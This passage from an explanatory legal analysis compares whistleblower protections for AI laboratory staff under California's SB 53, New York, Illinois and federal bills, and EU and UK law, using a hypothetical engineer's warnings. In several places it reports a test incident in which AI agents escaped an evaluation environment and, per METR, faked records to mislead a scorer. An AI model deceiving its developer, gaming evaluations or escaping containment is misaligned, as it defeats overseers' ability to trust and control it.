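SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly for company reports than for whistleblowers. The narrower definition covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure for its research prototype. The intrusion fits best under the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, because METR found that agents had faked some records and expected a scorer to read their transcripts. OpenAI could argue that nothing showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would have more trouble using the exception for tests, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit cyberattacks, not deception of OpenAI.

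Incident reports are exempt from the public-records law, so an outsider cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one. An employee may know, and if she reasonably believed that the company had missed a mandatory deadline, she could report that as a violation, whether or not she was a covered employee.

The safety staff OpenAI dismissed in the autumn might have difficulty using SB 53. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation, so they were probably covered employees. But Korbak says the dispute was over his communication with METR, which is not a recipient for protected disclosures under the law. He would have a better claim if he had raised a qualifying danger with his managers and could connect his dismissal to that.

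The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that the attorney general could do much about a reported danger if no law had been broken. He can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework, but SB 53 gives him no clear power to stop a dangerous activity that complies with both rules. California's suit against OpenAI may test how much he can do without that power. A public-nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's thresholds, and if one succeeds, an employee's warning about a test that appears lawful could become useful evidence in similar cases.

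### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to contain whistleblower protections of its own. The California committee's September analysis described the New York bill as protecting employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. But that analysis linked to an earlier version of the bill, so legislators may have removed those provisions before the June 2025 vote. By December, the San Francisco Public Press was reporting that New York would rely on its existing law, and the March 2026 amendments do not seem to have changed this.

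For most workers, New York's existing law, section 740, is better than SB 53. It has no casualty threshold and covers many contractors. The infrastructure engineer would not have to show that managing risk was part of her job. But she would lack California's anonymous channel, with its monthly replies and quarterly reports to directors. The RAISE Act may still help her indirectly, because section 740 protects reports of legal violations, which will include violations of the RAISE Act once it is in force.

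Illinois has its own frontier safety measure, SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with the California and New York laws and mentions "transparency, auditing, and whistleblower protection standards". This does not establish that SB 315 protects staff, because the document treats the three laws together and New York's apparently lacks such protection.

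Illinois employees can also rely on the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected employees who report, in good faith, a practice they believe poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It covers reports to supervisors and to government agencies. Like New York's section 740, it was not written for AI and has no threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars. An engineer in Chicago who sent the June email would therefore probably have a better claim than one in San Francisco.

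### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override these protections, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. The San Francisco Public Press reports that on 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them. The order can't repeal a state statute, so employees can still rely on SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

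Federal legislation is the more direct threat to these laws. On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call, Trahan's document says that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and overriding it. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to start again.

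A law with that wording would probably not override section 1102.5 or New York's section 740, because they apply to employers of every kind. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, which might help a lawyer argue that they regulate employment rather than AI development. But they apply only to frontier developers, which would give a company good reason to argue that Congress meant to override them.

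Overriding the rest of SB 53 would weaken the provisions even if they survived. The infrastructure engineer can report an ignored safety framework in California because state law requires the company to follow it. Without that requirement, she would have to show that the company's broken promise was unlawful for some other reason, such as deceiving customers. A federal duty to follow the framework would restore her position under section 1102.5, which also covers violations of federal statutes.

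SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore prevent an employee from telling California's attorney general about a danger. It might not prevent her from telling a federal authority with the right clearance, because that report may not conflict with the contract.

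## Federal bills to protect AI whistleblowers

A federal law could protect the engineer's warning in every state, including Texas, where she now has almost no protection. Six senators, three from each party, introduced such a bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. The Institute for Law & AI traces it partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps. The bill was still pending in November 2026.

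### What S. 1792 would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would ban retaliation for two kinds of report. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The other concerns an "AI violation", which means either of the following:

1. a violation of federal law that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that someone commits in the course of it
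2. a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

A company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any law, so the second definition would fill much of the gap in existing federal statutes. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum number of casualties. It would also protect an employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be mistaken.

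The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer can be almost any business, so a hospital technician who warned about a dangerous diagnostic model could have a claim. The definition of an AI system excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

Under S. 1792, staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem. Reports to Representative Casar would therefore be protected, but reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR would not. A state attorney general's office would arguably qualify, because the bill leaves out the word "Federal", which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses to limit which regulatory and law enforcement agencies are covered. Gitau, Sayidali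 and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a clause-by-clause analysis by two groups that support the bill, recommend naming state officials expressly.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls this route critical because administrative cases often take a long time. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, has another reason to let employees go to court. In 2010 he and another senator complained that the department's narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau and colleagues.

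Under the bill, an employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, following the procedures of a federal airline-safety law, which allows 90 days. An employee who waited a year would probably lose her claim. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year limit for filing a claim, but the bill applies that limit only to the lawsuit. The bill also sets a limit for lawsuits of three years from when the employee learns the key facts. Gitau and colleagues think the later of the two lawsuit limits applies, but the bill doesn't say so, and on a literal reading either one can end the case.

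An employee who won her case would get her job back, double back pay and her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or require her to go through arbitration before seeking relief.

### The June email under the bill

S. 1792 would cover the engineer whether she designs safety tests or maintains servers, and her manager is a valid recipient. But her email might not qualify for protection, because it reported a danger and the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger. Her employer would argue that nobody had yet failed to respond, since her manager was hearing about the open server for the first time in June.

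She could answer that the company already knew agents might try to escape, and that running cyberattack tests behind a server nobody had checked was itself a failure to respond. This argument is reasonable, but she would have much stronger legal protection if her manager ignored the email and she wrote again a week later. It would be odd for a law to protect the second warning better than the first, because the first gives the company more time to act.

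Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" for a related reason. They say no federal whistleblower law contains such a requirement. Under it, they argue, a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They overstate the burden somewhat, since a reasonable belief in both would be enough. But deleting the words would solve the engineer's problem, because she would then need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed.

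The clause on security vulnerabilities might help the engineer more. It covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI, which is a very low threshold, and it doesn't require a danger to the public. An unguarded route out of a test environment might also let someone copy a model or its secrets. However, she was worried about an agent escaping rather than about theft. If she had also reported a risk of theft, and had good reason to believe it, she would have a strong claim without having to show how much harm an escape might cause.

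Her late July report to the FBI would be simpler. The FBI is a law enforcement agency, and a break-in by AI agents during a test could be a federal offence committed while developing AI.

### Three gaps and the proposed repairs

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest federal proposal, but identify three gaps in it and in the related bills before Congress.

The bills protect employees only after they have reported a concern. A company could still ask an employee to sign a confidentiality agreement that she could defeat in court, and she might stay silent because she believed it was binding. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues propose banning such agreements outright, as SEC Rule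 21F-17 does for reports of securities violations. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

Copying the rule's wording would not be enough, because the SEC can bring a case without waiting for an employee to complain, and S. 1792 gives no agency that power over AI companies. Gitau and colleagues would let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Their draft applies the fines to violations of the ban on retaliation, so Congress would need to extend them to silencing agreements.

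S. 1792 prohibits retaliation only by an "employer" that pays the person making the report, so it does not fully protect outside testers. A METR researcher who reported OpenAI to a regulator would be protected if METR dismissed her, but not if OpenAI withdrew her access to its models. An academic who tests models without pay would have no protection. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement.

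The precedents for protecting AI testers' access are weaker than the argument for it. Sayidali and colleagues point to the SEC's award programme, which has long paid outsiders for information, but paying people for a report is different from protecting their access to a company. Gitau and colleagues cite a 2013 law that protects the staff of federal contractors, but it mainly restrains the contractors, not their clients. A rule for AI testers would therefore be fairly new. It would also have to let a laboratory cut off someone who had really misused its systems, which Sayidali and colleagues accept can be fair.

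The third problem is that the bill doesn't mention equity. Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. If a court refused to count equity as back pay, the award could shrink by about half. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back equity. They say all their changes are already in federal law, but Gitau and colleagues write that existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly deal with equity, so this sentence would also be new.

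Sayidali and colleagues begin with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Even with the added sentence, S. 1792 would probably not have helped him, because OpenAI threatened his equity over his refusal to sign, not over a report to an official or a manager. A ban on silencing agreements would have helped him more.

Gitau and colleagues suggest several smaller changes.

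| What S. 1792 leaves out | Proposed addition | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of state AI laws | Protect reports of them, including to state officials | The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of "any law" |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Protect staff who reasonably believe that obeying would break a federal law or a state AI law | Existing protection for federal employees |
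| Immigration status | Treat the withdrawal of a work-visa petition as retaliation, and let the worker stay for up to two years at a time | The POWER Act, which is itself only a proposal |
| Telling the public | Protect it if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious | Laws outside the United States |

The first addition matters most to staff outside California, who cannot use that state's general whistleblower law. A researcher in Austin who reports that her company is ignoring its SB 53 safety framework may have no protection. S. 1792 would protect her only if the company had also broken a federal law or failed to respond to a danger.

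The bill's timetable is a serious weakness for workers on visas. Someone who loses a job held on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but under the bill could not go to court for 180 days. The airline-safety procedures let the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause, but only after an investigation that may take longer than 60 days.

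### Would the bill protect too much?

In Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock said he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that, at most, it might not go far enough. Employers would disagree. The trade groups objected to SB 53 on the grounds that experts may reasonably disagree about what is dangerous, and that objection also applies to a federal law.

Courts have some experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which has been used to protect federal employees for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), about a police chief who had warned that a shortage of officers endangered the public, a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Judges could answer those questions about an open server, but they would find it harder for a model that might one day help to make a weapon,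 and would probably have to choose between experts. The bill does not define its vaguest phrase, "appropriately respond". Employers may still want to keep it because it gives them a defence.

S. 1792 has some safeguards against leaks. It does not protect reports to the press, and it covers only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse someone who broke into a restricted folder. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of report than SB 53 while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. But the bill has no rules for how recipients must handle what they learn. A report of a security vulnerability may describe exactly how to steal a model, and an employee could send it to any member of Congress, who could not be sued for reading it out in a debate. SB 53 at least requires California's officials to consider trade secrets and security before they share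 a report.

The words "lawful act" may also leave honest employees at risk. Federal trade-secret immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. If such a report contained a trade secret, the company could argue that disclosing it was unlawful and that S. 1792 therefore did not apply. Congress could fix both problems by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger and requiring officials to store them securely.

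Employers have most reason to worry that S. 1792 would reach ordinary employment disputes. The bill covers any federal violation "committed during" the development or use of AI, even one unrelated to safety. A data worker at an AI company who complained about unpaid overtime could argue that the underpayment was an AI violation. Federal wage law already prohibits retaliation over such complaints, but companies can often force those cases into private arbitration. S. 1792 would forbid forced arbitration of AI claims, which would give lawyers a reason to add one.

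The bill's procedures offer little defence against weak claims. Under the airline-safety law, the Labor Department can make someone who files a frivolous complaint pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. An employee would still have to prove that her report contributed to her dismissal, so a complaint she invented afterwards should fail. Limiting the first definition to laws on safety, security and deception of the public would remove most of the overtime cases and still protect the engineer.

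### From committee to the defence bill

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its health, education, labour and pensions committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. On 10 June 2025, more than 20 organisations called on Congress to pass the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Senator Chuck Grassley's office counts 22, including the National Whistleblower Center, Encode AI and the National Employment Law Project. They told Cassidy that employees and other insiders, not regulators, had usually been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was dangerous but still legal. Representative Jay Obernolte led a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. Neither bill appears to have won committee approval.

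In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed amendment 6115 to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792 and say the amendment strengthens them by adding contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

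Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill. The Congressional Record lists two other Grassley amendments, with slightly lower numbers, as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate received them and could consider them later. Most amendments of this kind never get a separate vote and become law only if negotiators from both chambers include them in the final text. Lau and colleagues report that negotiations were continuing as of 1 December, with much of the public argument over chip exports to China. It is not yet clear whether the final bill will contain the whistleblower provisions.

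Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent in late September, Legal 500 reports. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote but lets a single senator block a bill, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and the senator who blocked it does not seem to have been publicly identified or to have given a reason. A separate AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, failed the same week after a Republican objection, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. That objection does not show who opposed Grassley's bill.

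S. 1792 would not have become law before the elections even if the Senate had passed it. The House had already left in mid-September, and neither chamber expected to meet in October, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the much larger discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares the strengths of S. 1792 "to an extent". Those strengths include protecting reports based on a reasonable belief, covering reports made inside and outside the company, and banning forced arbitration.

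The draft was too broad for one committee, so its sponsors divided it. The House science committee passed 11 bills in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors put the safety rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the energy and commerce committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

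As Saxena describes it, the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. That list does not include protection for staff, so it is unclear whether the draft's whistleblower provisions were kept when the draft was split. Dropping them would be a problem because mandatory reviews would bring more outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and S. 1792 protects them poorly.

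According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act by late November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include new protection for staff.

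Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the June draft's three-year override of state laws a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. His organisation supports S. 1792, which does not override state law. Trahan's new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could probably keep SB 53's stricter provisions, including its anonymous reporting channel if the federal law had no equivalent.

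Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Supporters can reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it will get a new number and have to go through committee again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Coons may be better placed than Grassley to advance a new version of S. 1792. Reintroducing the bill would also give supporters an easy chance to fix its wording. If amendment 6115 becomes law first as part of the defence bill, staff will be protected sooner, but the law will include any flaws the amendment shares with S. 1792.

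Neither route is likely to help the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. US courts presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct, and S. 1792 has no provision that would make it retroactive. Even if the bill had been in force, Tomek Korbak would have had to show that he reported a danger or violation to a recipient listed in it. He might argue that METR's researchers were "working for" OpenAI when it invited them to investigate, but METR's independence would greatly weaken that argument.

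## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Outside evaluators such as METR, whom S. 1792 would protect poorly, have stronger protection in the European Union. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of wrongdoing through work, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The United Kingdom left the EU before it had to adopt the directive. Its own 1998 law covers fewer people but protects some warnings about danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

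### How the AI Act uses the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a warning from the European Commission, the EU's executive, that until then staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the act had no legal protection against retaliation. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems through a law known as the Omnibus. That law does not appear to have changed the start date for Article 87, which is in a different chapter, or for the duties on general-purpose models. But employees will have little to report under the high-risk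 rules until those rules apply.

Even if the invented engineer had worked in Paris, Article 87 would not have covered her June email or her late July report to the authorities, because both came before its start date of 2 August. The directive's older categories might have helped. Koivula and Koch point out in a guide to the two laws that these already covered breaches of rules on product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. If the agents had taken personal data in July, she could have reported that. Her June email about an open server would probably have fallen outside these categories, but Article 87 could cover a new report if she repeated the warning after 2 August.

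### Who can report, and to whom

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and the staff of suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place.

The directive covers breaches at other organisations that a person deals with through work, so an evaluator who reported an AI laboratory could qualify for protection if EU law governed the relationship. The directive's examples of retaliation include blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services, so a laboratory that ended an evaluator's contract over a report could be liable.

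To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. A "breach" includes a lawful act that defeats the purpose of an EU rule. A breach that has not happened yet also counts if it is "very likely to occur".

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases. Employees may go straight to an authority, though governments must encourage them to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work. Companies and authorities must keep a record of every report, but only for as long as necessary and proportionate.

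The engineer wrote to her manager and the security team, which may not have been her company's official channel. The directive protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which describes reporting through official channels. On a strict reading, the directive does not protect an email to a manager. Irish law protects disclosures to an employer whether or not they go through an official channel.

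### Going public, and what the employer must prove

The directive protects a public disclosure, for example to a newspaper, in two main situations. The first is that the person has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. The second is that she reasonably believes one of the following:

1. the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
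2. reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would have little prospect of success, for instance because someone may conceal or destroy evidence

The engineer's colleagues discussed her warning in a chat that deletes messages after 30 days, and an authority can take three months to respond. The messages could be gone by then, but that risk alone would probably not justify going to the press, because an authority can ask for records well before its deadline. She would have a much stronger reason if AI agents were attacking another company at the time.

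If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume retaliation. Her employer then has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. The employer could try to show that the manager who dismissed her did not know about the report. This may well be the usual defence when the report was anonymous.

No contract can waive rights under the EU Whistleblower Directive. An employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach does not violate a confidentiality agreement by making it, even if the report contains trade secrets. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Forwarding one relevant email to an authority is therefore much safer than it is under US law, but the directive would not excuse breaking into a restricted folder or copying gigabytes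 of unrelated files.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company the Office supervises, including former employees and self-employed collaborators. Everyone else can use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires names and contact details.

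A whistleblower can write to the AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold her name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives her a secure inbox, where she can track her report and answer questions without identifying herself. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within 14 whether the matter is in its remit, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

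Encryption protects the message on its way to the Office, but the contents can still point to its author. If only four people knew about the package server, the company would have a short list of suspects as soon as the Office asked about it. The directive protects an anonymous reporter who is later identified, but to benefit from the presumption of retaliation, she would have to show that she made the report. Her access to the inbox could help her show this.

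Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists duties a company might breach, including incident reporting, cybersecurity and, for models with systemic risk, assessing and reducing that risk. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale.

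The Office does not have to open a case for every tip, but if a tip includes a server name and a date, investigators know which log to request before the company's systems overwrite it. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool, and no public enforcement action is known to have started with a report through it.

### A danger that breaks no rule

A dangerous test may fall outside the AI Act. Article 2(8), in the copy of the act held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI says the main model in the July incident was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The company could argue that the exemption covered every test of the model.

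Article 55 supports the opposite view because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells, or for a test that uses one already on sale, and much weaker for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

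The engineer does not have to settle this before she reports, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the directive covers her information. Unsettled law makes a mistaken belief easier to defend. She could also argue that testing cyberattack agents behind an open server defeats the purpose of the cybersecurity rules. But the directive would not protect her if she believed that the test was dangerous but lawful and did not defeat the purpose of any EU rule.

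The voluntary code of practice fills little of this gap. OpenAI has signed it, but breaking a commitment in the code does not automatically breach the act. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the act, so a broken commitment may be evidence of a breach of Article 55. Whistleblowers are safer if their report links the broken commitment to that article.

The code's safety chapter also gives examples of a healthy "risk culture", one of which is not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. This goes further than the directive, because the risk need not involve a breach of EU law. But it is only an example of good practice in a voluntary document, so an employee could not easily enforce it in court.

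### Reporting from California to Brussels

An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, and the Office can act on her report because the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU. But Koivula and Koch write that the directive protects workers only if EU law governs their professional relationship. By their account, it covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works abroad under an EU contract. The engineer works in California under a Californian contract, so on their reading the directive would not protect her job.

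California law offers little help to an employee who reports an AI Act violation to the EU's AI Office. Section 1102.5 covers violations of US federal, state and local rules, not of the AI Act, and courts do not seem to have tested whether a foreign regulator counts as a government agency. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient. The federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to US officials, so her employer might sue her over any trade secrets she sent to the AI Office.

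She could send the same facts to California's attorney general if they also suggested a violation of state law. The law would protect her for that report, but her employer could claim that it dismissed her for the European one. Most of OpenAI's staff therefore benefit more from the European tool's anonymity than from the directive behind it.

### Uneven national law

A directive takes effect mainly through the laws each EU country writes to implement it. Every country had adopted its law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but in 2024 the Commission reported weaknesses in several of these laws, including in which breaches they covered and how they protected staff from retaliation. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five countries to pay penalties for adopting their laws late, including €34 million for Germany.

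Some countries protect more reports than the directive requires. French law covers reports of a threat or harm to the public interest, and Irish law covers reports of danger to any individual's health or safety. The engineer's June email would therefore have been more likely to qualify for protection in France or Ireland than under the directive alone.

Ireland has a different weakness. Koivula and Koch found nobody for AI on its list of "prescribed persons", the officials to whom workers can report matters within their remit. The *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* added authorities for pensions saving, gambling and the maritime area, but none for AI. Workers can still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general recipient.

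Koivula and Koch expect whistleblowers to be better protected if they report to national authorities than if they report directly to EU bodies. The directive treats the two alike on paper, but their caution is reasonable because a dismissed employee would bring her case before a national court, which would start from its own country's law.

### Danger under UK law

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting in the public interest and that their information tends to show one of these:

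1. a criminal offence
2. a failure to comply with a legal obligation
3. a miscarriage of justice
4. danger to the health or safety of any individual
5. damage to the environment
6. deliberate concealment of any of the above

A 2025 law added sexual harassment. The wrongdoing or danger can be in the past, under way or likely to happen.

The fourth category could cover a dangerous but lawful AI test, and danger to one person is enough. But the word "likely" can be an obstacle, because many warnings about AI concern accidents that are very serious but improbable. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), which concerned a suspected breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. A worker could answer that she has to believe only that people will probably be in danger, not that they will probably be hurt. The engineer would still have to explain how an agent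 on the internet could endanger anyone's health or safety.

The second category includes breaches of legal obligations that arise under foreign law. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could report a breach of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 to her employer and be protected under British law. The engineer's June email might also qualify if she had reason to believe that the open server broke a security promise in a customer contract.

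UK law covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people in business for themselves. An independent evaluator would often be better protected under the directive. The UK also has no equivalent of the EU's presumption. A claim over a dismissal succeeds only if the tribunal finds that the report was the main reason. For lesser penalties, such as a lost bonus, the report need only have materially influenced the decision, and the employer has to show why it acted.

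### The missing AI regulator

The conditions for protection are simplest when a worker reports to her employer. To be protected when reporting to a prescribed person, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter is within that person's remit. The UK government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, had no body for AI when it was updated in November 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *SRA designated “prescribed person” under Public Interest Disclosure Act* reports that an order of June 2026 added several bodies, including the regulator of solicitors and CIISA, which covers film, television, music and theatre. None of the bodies known to have been added is an AI regulator.

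An engineer in the UK would have to find the body whose remit best fits her concern. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data, and told Reuters in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils both accept reports about dangers to the public from people's work, and councils normally inspect offices. A London engineer worried about an escaping AI agent could therefore end up reporting it to her borough council, which is unlikely to have the technical knowledge to understand the report.

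The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, would understand her better. But it calls itself a research organisation, and the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance* says that the bodies on the list usually oversee their sector, often as its regulator. Ministers could still add the institute by order, without a new act of Parliament, even though it has no regulatory powers. It could then pass what it learned to a body with the power to intervene.

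Without such an order, a report to the institute must meet the stricter rules for wider disclosure, which also govern reports to the press. The worker must act reasonably and not for personal gain. According to the government's *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, she may qualify if she has already told her employer substantially the same thing. She may also qualify if there is no prescribed person and she reasonably believes her employer would destroy or conceal the evidence. So the lack of an AI regulator could make it easier to go to a newspaper, unless a tribunal decided that the Health and Safety Executive had been the right recipient. Separate rules apply to "exceptionally serious" failures, a term the law does not define.

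Suppose the agents took personal data in July, and the engineer also reported her company's unsafe tests to the European AI Office in September.

| Report | Engineer in an EU country | Engineer in London |
|---|---|---|
| June email to her manager and the security team | Probably not under the directive, though French or Irish law might cover it | Possibly, if she reasonably believed that someone's safety was likely to be in danger |
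| Late July report to the data-protection authority | Probably | Probably, because the Information Commissioner is on the list |
| September report to the European AI Office | Yes, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the AI Act covered the tests | Only if she met the conditions for wider disclosure |

### Reform in Britain

The UK government has promised new measures on AI incidents but has not described any of them as protection for whistleblowers. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also told AI companies to "listen when your scientists warn of severe dangers".

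According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. If so, a laboratory whose agents escaped would have no new duty to report the escape, and its staff would have no new kind of breach to disclose.

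Individual Members of Parliament, rather than the government, have also proposed an Office of the Whistleblower for all industries in several private members' bills. None appears to have become law. Such an office could direct the engineer to the right regulator, but Britain would still need a regulator that could act on a warning about AI.

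## Choosing a channel and proving retaliation

A British engineer with a warning about AI may struggle to find an official who can act on it, while an American engineer has more recipients to choose from. Her choice affects who learns her name, what the recipient can do about the danger, and whether she has a legal claim if her employer dismisses her.

### Where to take a warning

| Route | Who can act | Who learns her name | Usual protection in US law |
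|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, who may be able to pause a test at once | The manager and anyone he tells | Yes under Sarbanes-Oxley and California law, no under Dodd-Frank |
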